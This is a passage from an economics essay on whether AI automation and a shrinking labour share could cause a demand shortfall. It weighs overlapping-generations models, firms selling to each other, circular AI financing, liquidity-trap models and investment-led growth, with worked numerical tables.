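Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff, Guillermo LaGarda and Jeffrey Sachs describe the opposite failure in *Robots Are Us* (2015). In their model, people work when young and live off their savings when old. The owners of capital are therefore always retirees, who spend everything before they die. New capital can come only from the young, who can save only out of their wages.

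The model economy produces "corn" and "prayers." Corn stands for everything machines can make using capital and computer code, and prayers stand for services that need a person, such as therapy. Young people can either write code or provide the services. A change in technology then lets code last longer.

When code lasts longer, coders earn more at first because firms will pay more for it. People leave service jobs to write code, and those who stay also earn more because they have less competition. The young save more out of their higher pay, which increases capital and therefore output.

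The next generation inherits all that code and has less reason to write more. Kotlikoff's example, in Advisorpedia's *When Supply Outruns Demand*, is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It will always beat nearly everyone, so there is little demand for a new program that does the same. Coders now compete with code written by people who have retired or died. Many of them return to service work, which lowers pay there as well. Lower wages reduce saving, which leaves the economy with less capital, so it produces less than before despite having more code.

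In one simulation that Imas reports, the young save 20% of their wages, and the share of code that survives from one generation to the next rises from zero to 70%. National income rises by 7.8% at first, then falls to 4.2% below where it started. The capital stock ends up 65% smaller, wages are 25% lower, and long-run welfare is 16.5% lower.

With a saving rate of 85%, the same technology makes people permanently better off. The young then save enough for capital to keep up with the growing stock of code, even when their wages slip. Plentiful capital makes their work more valuable, which limits the fall in wages and helps sustain saving.

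In many economic models, a shortage of capital corrects itself because scarce capital earns a higher return, which leads people to save more. This doesn't happen in *Robots Are Us*, where young people with low wages have little to save whatever the return, and nobody leaves an inheritance. Kotlikoff contrasts this with Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory of new tasks, in which each household in effect lives forever and cares about its descendants. In that theory, the people who gain from automation leave money to those who lose, and these heirs can buy what the machines produce.

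Kotlikoff describes the result as demand limiting supply, but potential output itself shrinks. This isn't a shortage of aggregate demand in the usual sense, because everyone has a job and firms sell everything they make. Encouraging retirees to spend more would not help this economy, and encouraging the young to spend more would make it worse.

In *Robots*, Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) found that better robots are more likely to harm the young and later generations when saving is low and when people readily accept machine-made goods in place of human-made ones. In some versions of their model, a small improvement in robots leaves people worse off, while a large one leaves them better off. Policies that move income between generations can let everyone gain.

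Each period in *Robots Are Us* lasts 30 to 40 years, as Imas points out, so governments and pension funds would have a long time to notice that capital was running down. The assumption that owners spend everything also fits ordinary retirees much better than the people who own most of the shares. Those people save heavily and leave a lot to their heirs. If these shareholders also end up owning most of the AI, a shortage of savings seems less likely than a surplus.

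## Whether firms could live by selling to each other

If the owners of AI save most of the money that workers used to spend, firms will need other buyers. Mao considers the objection that companies could keep investing and become each other's customers. Mao answers that companies stop investing when investment no longer earns a return, which is how past investment booms in the United States, the Soviet Union and China ended.

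The strongest version of the objection is that AI could remove this limit. Mao thinks returns have always depended on people because only people carried gains from one industry to the rest. Cars, for example, made other industries more productive by making their workers more mobile. If AI systems could develop innovations and spread them across industries, investment might remain profitable without many human customers.

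### How much firms already sell to each other

US statistics seem to support the objection. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) measures *gross output*, the total sales of all industries, including sales to other industries. The St. Louis Fed's *Gross Output by Industry* (2026) puts the gross output of private industries at $50.1 trillion a year in the second quarter of 2026. Consumer spending was $22.0 trillion, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2026), so firms sold more than twice as much as households bought.

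The Skousen Report's *Good Sign* (2026) puts business spending at $36.1 trillion in late 2025 and consumer spending at $21.4 trillion. The economist Mark Skousen has argued for decades that such figures disprove the idea that consumers drive the economy. He cites Say's law and calls consumer spending the effect of prosperity, not the cause.

Skousen's figure is so high partly because it includes the full sales of shops and wholesalers. If a supermarket buys a loaf for $3 and sells it for $4, BEA counts only the $1 difference as the supermarket's output. Skousen counts the full $4, and doing this throughout the economy adds more than $11.5 trillion. The figure for business spending also includes investment.

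The result is more modest in the official figures. Gross output, including government, was $54.7 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, and GDP was roughly $32 trillion. The difference of about $23 trillion is intermediate sales, which were slightly higher than the $21.5 trillion that households spent.

Intermediate sales can also grow when the economy produces nothing extra. Suppose a law firm earns 100 from its clients and pays 60 in wages. It lays off half its staff and pays an AI supplier 30 to do their work. Gross output rises from 100 to 130, but GDP is still 100, because clients still pay 100 for the same legal advice. Replacing employees with AI services therefore increases firms' purchases from each other, even if final buyers don't buy more.

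Something like this may already be happening. BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) shows real gross output growing at an annual rate of 5.0% in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% for real GDP. Ordinary outsourcing or a change in which industries are growing could also explain the gap.

### Groceries without a shopper

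Suppose a mine sells ore to a steelworks, which sells steel to a lorry maker, which sells a lorry to a delivery company. The delivery company carries food to a grocer, and households buy the groceries.

| Sale | Amount | Kind of sale | If households stop buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ore to the steelworks | 5 | intermediate | 5, for now |
| Steel to the lorry maker | 15 | intermediate | 15, for now |
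| Lorry to the delivery company | 40 | investment | 40, for now |
| Deliveries to the grocer | 20 | intermediate | 0 |
| Food to the grocer | 50 | intermediate | 0 |
| Groceries to households | 100 | consumption | 0 |
| **Total sales** | **230** | | **60** |
| **Counted in GDP** | **140** | | **40** |

Firms make 130 of the 230 in purchases, but those purchases depend on households buying groceries. If households stop, the grocer has no use for food or deliveries, and sales fall by 170. The lorry sale still goes through because the delivery company has already ordered it. With nothing to carry, though, the company won't order another, and then the steel and ore sales disappear too.

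Firms also can't make a profit as a group by selling each other inputs. If a consultancy pays a software company 100 and the software company pays the consultancy 100, each has 100 in revenue and 100 in costs. Neither has anything left for wages or dividends, however many times they repeat this.

The Polish economist Michał Kalecki worked out in the 1930s that, in an economy without government or foreign trade, total profits equal investment plus what owners consume, minus what workers save. In the economy of 100, firms invest 15, owners consume 8 out of their profits, baseline consumption adds 23, and workers save 6 of their wages, so profits are 15 + 8 + 23 − 6 = 40. Intermediate sales don't appear in the sum, however large they are.

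Investment still counts when firms' accounts are added together, and it doesn't require consumers to buy anything that year. The delivery company pays 40 for a lorry and still owns it at the end of the year, so the payment is not a cost that cancels the lorry maker's revenue. The objection that firms could sell to each other therefore has to rely on investment, if it works at all.

### How much investment it would take

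A reader of Imas's essay applied a simple version of this argument to the island of fish and coconuts, saying that wages don't disappear because somebody has to build the automatic coconut harvester. That is true as long as people build the harvesters and the owners keep ordering them.

In the economy of 100, with a labour share of 5%, workers earn 5 and spend 4.5, while owners earn 95 and spend 19. Baseline consumption adds 23, bringing total consumption to 46.5. To keep output at 100, firms must invest the other 53.5, compared with 15 before AI.

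| Labour share | Consumption at an output of 100 | Investment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 85 | 15 |
| 50% | 78 | 22 |
| 30% | 64 | 36 |
| 5% | 46.5 | 53.5 |

If firms kept investing 15, output would fall to about 50. Imas instead assumes that they keep investing 15% of their sales, which lowers output to about 37. If owners spent 40 cents of each extra dollar instead of 20, the investment needed would fall to 34.5.

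Imas considers investment of more than half of output unrealistic unless firms find many more profitable projects. The example shows why. Buildings and machines are worth 300, or three years of output, and investment of 15 a year replaces the 5% that wears out. Investing 53.5 a year would add 38.5 to the stock in the first year and double it to about 610 after ten years, while firms still sold only 100 a year.

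The new machines would have enough work only if output grew too. For the capital stock to stay at three years of output, the economy would have to grow by about 13% a year. Some people expect AI to bring growth like that, and Imas mentions that Elon Musk has predicted double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months. If they are right, investment above 50% of output is not absurd, though it's harder to say whether such growth could last with few consumers.

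Even with a smaller fall in the labour share, such as the ten percentage points in the Citrini scenario, firms would have to invest a lot more to make up for the lost consumption. At Imas's spending rates, they would have to raise investment by 7% of GDP, or about $2.2 trillion a year.

### What AI investment has added so far

The current AI boom is the best available test of whether investment can sustain an economy. Six large AI firms committed about $300 billion to capital investment in 2025, according to Liberty Street Economics' *AI’s Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's blog. Citadel Securities' figure for 2026, which uses a different definition, is $650 billion, or 2% of GDP. AI investment would have to be more than four times that to offset the fall in the labour share in the Citrini scenario.

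Even investment worth 2% of GDP can add a lot to growth while it is rising quickly. Wray (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, attributes 40% of US growth in the first half of 2025 to the AI boom. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with ties to labour unions, found a similar contribution in *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S*. It reports that investment of the kinds AI needs added 0.76 percentage points to growth in that half-year. But such investment had also added 0.4 points in an average year between 2007 and 2019, so only about 0.36 points were unusual.

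Some of that money also went abroad. If a US company buys a $10 million server from Taiwan, statisticians add $10 million to investment and subtract $10 million for imports, so US output doesn't change. EPI suggests that a third or more of the equipment might be imported. If a third of the unusual investment was spent on imports, the boom added about a quarter of a point.

The boom was much larger in 2026. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reported that business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, and that investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4%. BEA first estimated GDP growth at 3.4%, then raised it to 4.3% in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), mainly because investment and consumer spending were higher than it had thought.

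Imports offset much of this as well. The consulting firm RSM's *Don’t be fooled by slowing GDP. The economy is strong* (2026) estimates that AI-related imports took a full point off growth in the second quarter. The economist James Hamilton's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), on Econbrowser, describes AI investment's contribution in the third quarter as big, but more modest after subtracting imports. He found that the main change from the second quarter, on the first estimate, was in stocks of unsold goods. Data centres were also competing with housing for resources, and residential investment fell at a rate of 3.3%.

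Consumer spending still added more to growth than business investment did. It was 68% of GDP in late 2025 (BEA, 2026) and grew at a rate of 3.8% in Rainey's figures, adding about 2.6 points to growth. Business investment is about 14% of GDP, so its 12.7% growth added about 1.8 points before subtracting imports. Consumer spending may not keep growing this fast, since Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reported that inflation-adjusted spending stalled in October.

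Mao listed three signs that would show firms were starting to do without consumers: high unemployment and low inflation despite strong growth, a shrinking share of consumption in GDP, and profits that rise because firms sell more to each other and spend less on staff. By late 2026, profits were rising strongly, but unemployment was low and inflation was high. Consumer spending was about 6% higher than a year earlier, before adjusting for inflation.

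Investment also has to keep rising to add to growth. If AI firms spend $650 billion this year and the same next year, their spending supports as much demand in the second year as in the first but adds nothing to growth. If consumption were falling, investment would have to rise every year to keep total spending level.

### China's long investment boom

China has come closer than any other large economy to the proportions in Imas's example. Investment rose from about a third of output in 2000 to about 47% in 2011, while household consumption fell from about 47% to about 35%. The economy grew by about 10% a year in that decade. An economy can therefore grow fast while households buy a small and shrinking share of its output.

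The Chinese example also supports the objection in another way. At the peak, households and the government together consumed about half of output, close to the 46.5% in the example with a labour share of 5%. Investment on that scale was also profitable for a long time. In *The Return to Capital in China* (2006), Chong-En Bai, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Yingyi Qian estimated that capital earned about 20% a year from 1998 onwards. China had few motorways, modern factories or good apartments, so there was plenty worth building.

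But Chinese consumption still grew by several percent a year, though more slowly than the rest of the economy, and workers' pay rose quickly. In the AI case, by contrast, most people would lose their income, and firms would be investing in a country that already has roads, offices and factories.

China also had customers abroad. Exports rose to more than a third of output by 2006 and exceeded imports by almost 9% of output in 2007. Many of the new factories made goods for American and European shoppers. When those shoppers cut back in the 2008 financial crisis, the government told banks to lend for construction and infrastructure, and investment rose further to replace the lost sales.

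The returns then fell. Dividing the share of output that a country invests by its growth rate gives a rough measure of how much it has to invest for each extra unit of annual output. By this measure, China invested about 3 units in 2007, 5 in 2011 and 8 in 2024. Debt owed by households, firms and the government rose from about 140% of output in 2008 to almost 290%. Loren Brandt and colleagues estimated in *China's Productivity Slowdown and Future Growth Potential* (2020) that productivity growth fell from 2.8% a year in the decade before the crisis to 0.7% in the decade after it. A property slump began in 2021, after developers had built more flats than people wanted to buy at the asking prices.

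This fits Mao's account of why investment booms end, but it does not rule out a longer boom if AI can keep finding profitable things to build, which Chinese planners and property developers could not.

### Foreign customers and governments

A country can replace its own shoppers with foreign ones, as China partly did. In the economy of 100 with a labour share of 5%, if investment stayed at 15, exports would have to exceed imports by 38.5% of output, more than four times China's peak surplus. Countries cannot all do this, because one country's surplus is another's deficit. If AI displaced workers in most rich countries at once, foreign shoppers would be short of money too.

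Governments are more promising customers. A government can buy a hospital, a road or a warship without needing a private customer for it afterwards. In 1944, government purchases, mostly for the war, made up almost half of US output. Factories ran at full capacity even though civilians couldn't buy new cars. A government could keep firms busy in the same way by taxing or borrowing the money that owners of AI would otherwise save, and spending it.

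Whether people lived well in such an economy would depend on what the government bought, since hospitals and schools would replace some of what households lost but warships would not.

### Suppliers who pay their customers

Some AI companies have started to finance their own customers, which critics call *circular financing*. In September 2025 the chip maker Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in stages as OpenAI deployed Nvidia's systems. OpenAI had also agreed to buy computing power from the cloud company Oracle, reportedly $300 billion worth over about five years, and Oracle buys many of its chips from Nvidia. Under a similar deal made in October 2025, OpenAI can acquire up to 160 million shares in the chip maker AMD for a cent each as it buys AMD's chips.

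In a simplified example of how circular deals affect demand, Nvidia pays OpenAI 10 for new shares, OpenAI pays Oracle 10 for computing, and Oracle pays Nvidia 10 for chips. Nvidia pays a factory in Taiwan 3 to make the chips.

| Step | What it is | Effect on US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia buys OpenAI shares for 10 | change of ownership | 0 |
| OpenAI buys computing for 10 | intermediate purchase | 0 |
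| Oracle buys chips for 10 | investment | +10 |
| Nvidia pays 3 for manufacturing in Taiwan | import | −3 |
| **Total** | | **+7** |

The deal does add to demand. Somebody designs the chips and somebody builds the data centre, and they earn real money that they can spend. (If OpenAI uses the computing to train a new model, statisticians may count some of the cost as investment in software, which would raise the total.)

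But the deal doesn't bring in a new customer. Nvidia reports 10 in sales, but it has also paid out 10 in cash, so it has in effect swapped its chips for a stake in OpenAI. Oracle's revenue of 10 comes from OpenAI, which loses the same amount. The companies can do the same next year only if somebody puts in another 10. The stake pays off only if people and businesses outside this group of companies eventually pay for what OpenAI makes.

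Most of the money for these purchases has to come from outside the circle. New Street Research, an analyst firm, estimated that Nvidia would receive $35 billion in chip purchases or lease payments for every $10 billion it put into OpenAI. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $175 billion a year on average, and expected revenue to reach an annual rate of more than $20 billion. Sales to customers were therefore paying for only a small part of OpenAI's planned spending at that point.

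The telecoms boom of the late 1990s is a precedent. Equipment makers such as Lucent lent their customers money to buy equipment. When the boom ended, many of the customers went bankrupt, and Lucent lost both the loans and the sales.

Economists disagree about how dangerous the financing of AI is. Wray compares it with the arrangements that collapsed in 2008. EPI saw little sign of fragility in national data, because firms were still paying for most of their investment out of profits. Liberty Street Economics found that this had begun to change in late 2025, when the large AI firms' capital spending exceeded the cash their operations brought in. These firms raised more than $100 billion in new debt and signed leases worth hundreds of billions. Insurers, asset managers and pension funds hold much of the debt, so losses on it would reach people outside the industry.

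### Living off investors

Companies that lose money can survive for years on what investors give them, so some people think firms could live off investors instead of customers. This would raise demand only if companies issued new shares and spent the money on staff, computing or buildings. Buying existing shares only changes who owns them.

The money also has to come from somebody's savings. In the economy with an output of 100 and a labour share of 5%, households save 76.5, nearly all of it owners' money. Of this, 23 would pay for other households' baseline consumption, directly or through loans. The remaining 53.5 keeps output at 100 only if companies use it to build things. If owners buy existing shares with it instead, share prices rise and the goods stay unsold.

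Higher share prices raise shareholders' spending a little. EPI's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* estimates that this effect and AI firms' capital spending together add more than a percentage point to US growth, with the share-price effect the more important of the two. Much of the AI boom's support for the economy therefore still comes from consumers, mostly rich ones. EPI expects this consumer spending and AI firms' capital spending to fall together, because the expected profits that raise the firms' share prices are also their reason for building data centres.

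## When savings fail to become investment

Interest rates normally give firms a reason to invest the owners' savings. When people want to save more than firms want to borrow, lenders have to accept lower interest rates, and cheaper loans make more projects worth building. For example, a warehouse that costs $10 million and earns $500,000 a year after upkeep loses money if the builder borrows at 6% but makes money at 4%. Lower rates also give owners less reason to save, so they spend more.

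The *real* interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation. The *natural rate of interest*, or "r-star", is the real rate at which total spending equals potential output. Nobody can observe it directly, so central banks rely on estimates of it when they set short-term rates.

Central banks also can't set rates as low as they like. Savers can hold banknotes, which pay zero interest, so few would accept a rate much below zero. If people expect 2% inflation, a rate of zero means a real rate of −2%, and the real rate can't go much lower. When the natural rate is below that floor, the economy is in a *liquidity trap*, a state in which interest rates cannot fall far enough to bring spending up to potential output. Output then falls until people are too poor to save more than firms want to invest. The US Federal Reserve reached the floor in practice, keeping its rate near zero from the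 end of 2008 to the end of 2015.

### How automation could cause a slump

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model how automation could put an economy in this position. Production in their model consists of many small tasks, and buyers spend the same amount on each. Machines do every task they can, because they are cheaper than people at those tasks, and AI increases the number they can do. The fraction of tasks that machines do therefore equals the capital share, which is the fraction of national income that goes to owners of capital. If AI raises that share from 40% to 43%, three percentage points of national income move from workers to owners.

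In the model, workers make up 90% of the population, own nothing and spend everything they earn. The other 10% own all the capital and enjoy being wealthy for its own sake, so they spend a smaller fraction of their wealth as they get richer. Initially, they spend about 1 cent a year of an extra dollar of wealth, close to the lower of the two estimates for American shareholders. Money wages adjust slowly, so people can be out of work for a long time.

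Suppose first that the central bank keeps the real interest rate where it was. Output (Y) equals total spending, and workers spend their whole share, (1 − J)Y, where J is the capital share. The rest of output must therefore go to the owners' consumption and to investment:

JY = owners' consumption + investment

Both terms on the right depend on the owners' wealth, which depends on the interest rate and their income, JY. At a fixed interest rate, the two sides are equal at only one level of JY. In the example, capital earns 5.5% a year after wear and tear, and owners start out spending exactly that return. If they were richer, they would try to save part of their return. At an unchanged interest rate, nobody would invest the extra savings, so goods would go unsold, profits would fall, and the owners would end up with the wealth they had before.

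Owners' income therefore stays at 40 while their share of output rises to 43%, so output must fall to 40 / 0.43, or 93. Workers' income falls from 60 to 53, and employment falls by about 13%. In general, output after automation divided by output before equals the old capital share divided by the new one.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that owners value wealth for its own sake. If they wanted it only for what it could buy, they would spend their whole return however rich they became, and demand could keep up with output. The saving behaviour of the richest Americans since the 1980s makes the assumption reasonable, but nobody knows whether it would hold for people who became rich from AI.

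### Why better machines don't bring more investment

Firms in the model could buy more machines, but they don't. A $1 machine has to bring in 20.5 cents a year: 15 cents to cover wear and tear and 5.5 cents as the return. After automation, machines' share of each dollar of sales rises by 7.5%, but sales fall by 7%. The two effects cancel exactly, so machines' total income stays the same and can support only as much capital as before.

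If the central bank kept everyone in work, the same advance in AI would eventually raise output by 10%, mostly because firms would build more capital. In the slump, firms never build that capital, and potential output rises by less than 1%. Fornaro and Wolf warn that anyone who looked only at unemployment would underestimate the damage.

As in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, each firm ignores the sales that others lose when it replaces workers. In the example, firms that switch from people to machines cut costs by 23% and sell about a fifth more, while all other firms sell 7–8% less. If machines cut costs by less than about 7%, even the firms that switched would lose sales. Fornaro and Wolf call this a "paradox of productivity".

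### When the central bank responds

Any central bank would cut interest rates if employment fell by 13%. The table shows where the example economy settles in the long run under different policies, with output starting at 100.

| | Before AI | Real rate held fixed | Safe rate stuck at zero | Full employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' consumption | 60 | 53 | 58.3 | 62.7 |
| Owners' consumption | 10.7 | 10.7 | 11.0 | 11.3 |
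| Investment | 29.3 | 29.3 | 32.9 | 36.0 |
| **Output** | **100** | **93** | **102.2** | **110** |
| Employment | 100 | 87 | 94 | 100 |
| Return on capital | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| Real rate on safe bonds | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0% | −0.4% |

In the last column, the central bank does whatever keeps everyone employed, and AI causes a boom. Firms start by investing heavily in the machines they need for the new tasks. Workers are worse off in the first years because their share of income drops at once, while productivity rises only as the machines are installed. Later they consume about 4.5% more than before AI, because output has grown by more than their share has shrunk. This gain depends on how far their share falls. With 57% of a bigger economy, workers can come out ahead, but with 5% they would need the economy to grow twelvefold.

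The early years also bring inflation. If machines took over the extra tasks overnight, before anyone had built more machines, potential output would rise by only 0.6%. Firms would need fewer people, and everyone could keep a job only if real wages fell by about 4%. Employers rarely cut pay in money terms, so the central bank would have to let prices rise to keep everyone employed. Fornaro and Wolf's simulation spreads the change over several years, which makes the inflation milder.

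A central bank that insisted on stable prices would have to raise interest rates at the start, which would put people out of work. This conflict between stable prices and employment is worst for what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so technologies", which replace workers without raising productivity much. Interest rates also affect the whole economy, so a cut large enough to help laid-off office workers would raise spending on builders and nurses too, even if employers already couldn't find enough of them.

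Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Federal Reserve, has argued that AI will hold prices down by raising productivity. Fornaro and Wolf think this leaves out the effect on demand for workers. Liberty Street Economics gives another reason to expect inflation first: firms pay for reorganisation, data systems and computing before they see the gains. Memory chip prices have already risen a lot. When Warsh discussed AI with other central bankers in July 2026, they kept returning to the problem that the investment needed for a productivity boom is inflationary in the near term, according to The Next Web (2026).

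### How close the floor is

The natural rate, the safe rate needed for full employment, rises during the investment boom and then falls below where it started, because workers have a smaller share of income to spend. In the example, it ends up at −0.4%. Fornaro and Wolf assume that the central bank can't get the real rate below zero, so the economy falls into a liquidity trap. Output is then 2% higher than before AI instead of 10%, and workers consume slightly less than they used to.

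A floor of zero on the real rate is stricter than the one central banks face. With expected inflation of 2%, the floor is about −2%, so a natural rate of −0.4% would cause no trap. In the same model, raising the capital share by ten points, about the change in the Citrini scenario, lowers the natural rate to roughly −1.9%. Central banks could therefore handle a small shift of income towards owners, but one as large as Citrini's would use up nearly all their room to cut rates.

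A central bank can also buy long-term bonds to push down long-term rates, as the Federal Reserve did after 2008, but the model leaves this out. It leaves out other shocks too, such as a recession, which would be much harder to fight if rates were already near the floor.

### Paying firms to employ people

Fornaro and Wolf propose *employment subsidies*, in which the government pays part of firms' wage bills with money raised by taxing owners. A cut in taxes on labour would have the same effect. In the example, a subsidy of 5% of wages would cost 3% of output and raise workers' share of income from 57% back to 60%.

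The subsidy helps with both of the central bank's problems. It makes labour cheaper for firms, so they can keep people on without a rise in prices, and it moves income to people who spend it, which supports demand when interest rates can't fall. A government cheque would also support demand, but it wouldn't make labour cheaper.

The timing of the subsidy matters, though. At full employment, the extra spending by workers pushes up interest rates and crowds out investment in the machines that would raise output later. In a liquidity trap, the extra spending increases investment, because firms invest more when they expect to sell more. Fornaro and Wolf therefore advise governments to set the subsidy carefully, and they assume it is too small to change which tasks firms automate. A subsidy large enough to make people cheaper than machines would slow automation, but would cost far more. The subsidy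 also does nothing directly for people who have no job.

Shearing (2026), the chief economist at Capital Economics, agrees in *On that AI "doom loop"* that demand could fall if a few technology firms made huge profits and saved them. But Shearing argues that governments could tax the profits and spend the money, and that the pandemic showed they can act quickly on a large scale.

### The spiral in Imas's example

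Imas reaches a much deeper slump by letting firms cut investment as their sales fall. With investment still at 15, a labour share of 5% would shrink the economy from 100 to about 50. At that level of sales, firms own twice as many machines as they need, so they cut investment to 7.5.

That cut reduces sales again, to about 40, and firms respond by investing 6, which lowers output to 38. The process stops near 37, with a capital stock of about 112, down from 300. Economists call this a *multiplier-accelerator* spiral, because each fall in spending cuts investment and each cut in investment reduces spending. Fornaro and Wolf's formula gives a similar answer for the same collapse in the labour share, an output of 42. (They list Imas's essay and a 2026 paper by Hyunjoon Lim as variants of their own idea.)

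Imas argues that lower interest rates wouldn't help, because workers have no income and owners already have all they want. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, however, lower rates work well until they can't be cut further, since they make machines cheaper to finance and saving less attractive. Imas's example can't show which view is right, because investment in it depends only on sales.

### Why investment might not dry up

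Both slumps above can happen only if firms see no point in expanding, which Patel finds hard to believe in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*. If AI can do any job, each new chip factory adds workers as well as machines, and the return on building one would be too high to pass up.

Trammell explains in *Capital in the 22nd Century* why AI could keep the return on capital from falling as owners accumulate more of it. Labour and capital have always needed each other. A workshop with ten carpenters has little use for an eleventh hammer, so as owners accumulate capital, its return falls and the carpenters' pay rises. If machines could do the carpenters' work, owners could add machines along with the hammers, and the extra hammers would be used.

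*Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026) builds this idea into a model. A data centre running AI counts as capital, but it does the work of people. Firms divide each new dollar between AI and ordinary equipment to keep the ratio of equipment to work constant, so the return on capital stays flat over a wide range of investment. The return starts to fall again only when AI runs into limits on data, computing or firms' ability to reorganise.

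Owners in Caballero's model value wealth as much as those in Fornaro and Wolf's, but here their saving supports investment. As AI moves income to them, they save more, interest rates fall, and a very large capital stock becomes cheap to maintain. The economy can settle in a state with little AI or one with a lot. Wages are higher in the state with more AI because workers have more equipment to use, although their share of income is smaller.

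Getting from one state to the other is difficult. Investors who priced companies correctly would never pay enough to start the boom, so the economy needs a period in which investors are too optimistic. High share prices lead firms to build, and each year of building reduces the optimism needed to continue. Meanwhile, investors become less optimistic as they see that returns are lower than they had hoped. If firms build enough before the optimism runs out, share prices fall but the data centres stay in use. If not, the boom collapses and the economy returns to where it began. Mild optimism can work better than extreme optimism if it lasts longer.

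This only partly supports Patel's side. It shows that saving by rich owners can finance a permanently larger economy, but also that investment could stop suddenly even when the technology is real. The model has no unemployment, so it can't show how much such a stop would harm workers.

In the same conversation, Imas also argues that if returns on capital did fall, rich people would have less reason to invest and would consume more instead, which would limit any shortage of spending. Trammell replies that people who never tire of accumulating capital save the most, so over time they own most of the wealth, and they are the least likely to switch to consumption.

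The two sides are also partly talking about different technologies. Patel and Trammell consider AI that can do everything, while Fornaro and Wolf consider AI that takes over another 3% of tasks. A high return protects demand best when AI is extremely productive. The more worrying case is AI that can replace many workers but isn't productive enough to make firms want twice as many data centres.

### What interest rates show so far

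Fornaro and Wolf predict that a falling labour share will eventually bring the natural rate down with it. US data since 2000 fit this prediction. *The R\*–Labor Share Nexus* (Sophia Cho and John Williams, Liberty Street Economics, 2026) shows that the labour share in US business fell from 60–65% to about 55%, while estimates of the natural rate fell from between 2.5% and 4% to about 1%. A natural rate one percentage point lower is associated with a labour share about 2.5 points lower. This is close to Fornaro and Wolf's example, in which the natural rate falls by 0.9 points when the labour share falls by 3.

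The rule that output falls in proportion is a benchmark rather than a forecast, as the same period shows. At a fixed interest rate, a fall in the labour share from 62% to 55% would have cut output by about 16%, but US output kept growing, partly because interest rates came down.

But the record doesn't show that lost wages caused the fall in interest rates. Cho and Williams warn that two series can move together by chance or because something else drives both. Slower growth and longer lives, for example, could lower both the labour share and the natural rate. If slow growth was the cause, faster growth from an AI boom would raise both, the opposite of what Fornaro and Wolf expect.

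Other researchers expect AI to raise the natural rate. Rachel (2025) estimated in *What Next for r\*?* that shifts in the supply of savings and the demand for capital lowered the rate by about 5 percentage points in rich countries over the past half-century. Rachel (2026) added AI to that model in June for a Bank of England conference. Even in the pessimistic case, with weak productivity gains, much higher profit margins and a capital share four points higher, the natural rate rises relative to its projected path, though by less than one point. Income shifts toward capital by nearly the same amount as in Fornaro and Wolf's example, but the effect on the rate is the opposite because automation in Rachel's model mainly makes firms want more capital.

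Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, estimate that firms' current investment makes sense if AI adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to GDP by 2030. They also estimate that the safe interest rate rises by about half a point. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises by about 3 points, because such a future is very risky. These estimates reflect what investors believe, and in Caballero's model investors can be wrong for years.

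Philip Lane, who sits on the European Central Bank's executive board, considers AI's net effect on the natural rate of interest uncertain. In Lane (2026), *AI and monetary policy*, optimism about future income raises the rate, while fear of losing work and rising inequality hold it down. If AI raises productivity once and productivity then levels off, the rate would return to its old level. It would stay higher only if AI permanently raised economic growth. Europe's rate might fall in any case if savers there invested in American and Chinese AI instead of local firms.

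Recent bond yields are consistent with the optimists' view. A Reuters column reported that long-term yields had been rising as AI firms raised their spending plans, and that the bank Barclays and the Institute of International Finance both expect a higher natural rate. But the column also attributed the rise in yields partly to inflation caused by oil prices. And Cho and Williams (2025), in *Are Financial Markets Good Predictors of R-Star?*, found that market rates add little to economic models' predictions of future real rates.

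Today's high interest rates wouldn't show which side is right, even if they were a reliable guide, because Fornaro and Wolf and Caballero all expect the natural rate to rise while firms are building. The US labour share is already at its lowest since the Second World War, according to Liberty Street Economics' *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), but its recent fall looks much like earlier ones, so it isn't a clear sign of AI either.

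The two accounts diverge once the building slows. If Patel and Trammell are right, new data centres will keep earning high returns from paying customers, and firms will keep borrowing at high real rates to build them. In Fornaro and Wolf's account, the return on capital declines and real rates drop towards the floor while the labour share keeps falling. Unemployment would then rise even with rates near zero, which has not happened so far.

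## Whether an economy could run on machines making machines

If robots and data centres keep earning high returns, their owners could reinvest for decades while households buy a shrinking share of what the economy makes. Whether firms could sell to each other instead then depends on whether production can keep growing in the long run while consumption shrinks. Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, an economist in the Russian Empire, argued in the 1890s that it can.

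Tugan-Baranovsky started from Karl Marx's *reproduction schemes*, numerical examples in *Capital*. Marx divided the economy into two departments, one making machines and materials and the other making consumer goods, and worked out how much each must buy from the other for everything to sell. In *The Marxian equations of reproduction and modern economics* (1968), Kalecki simplified the schemes by counting raw materials as part of the goods they end up in. This leaves only investment goods and consumer goods, so sales of intermediate goods are no longer counted separately.

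If owners buy fewer consumer goods and more machines, demand moves from one to the other, but the total doesn't fall. In *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913), the economist Rosa Luxemburg quotes Tugan-Baranovsky's conclusion that society's total consumption can fall while total demand rises.

In the example economy of 100, capital is still worth three years of output, and 5% of it wears out each year. We now assume that consumption shrinks by 5% a year, firms invest everything that households don't buy, and the new machines need no extra workers.

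| Year | Consumption | Investment | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| 5 | 66 | 52 | 118 |
| 10 | 51 | 182 | 233 |

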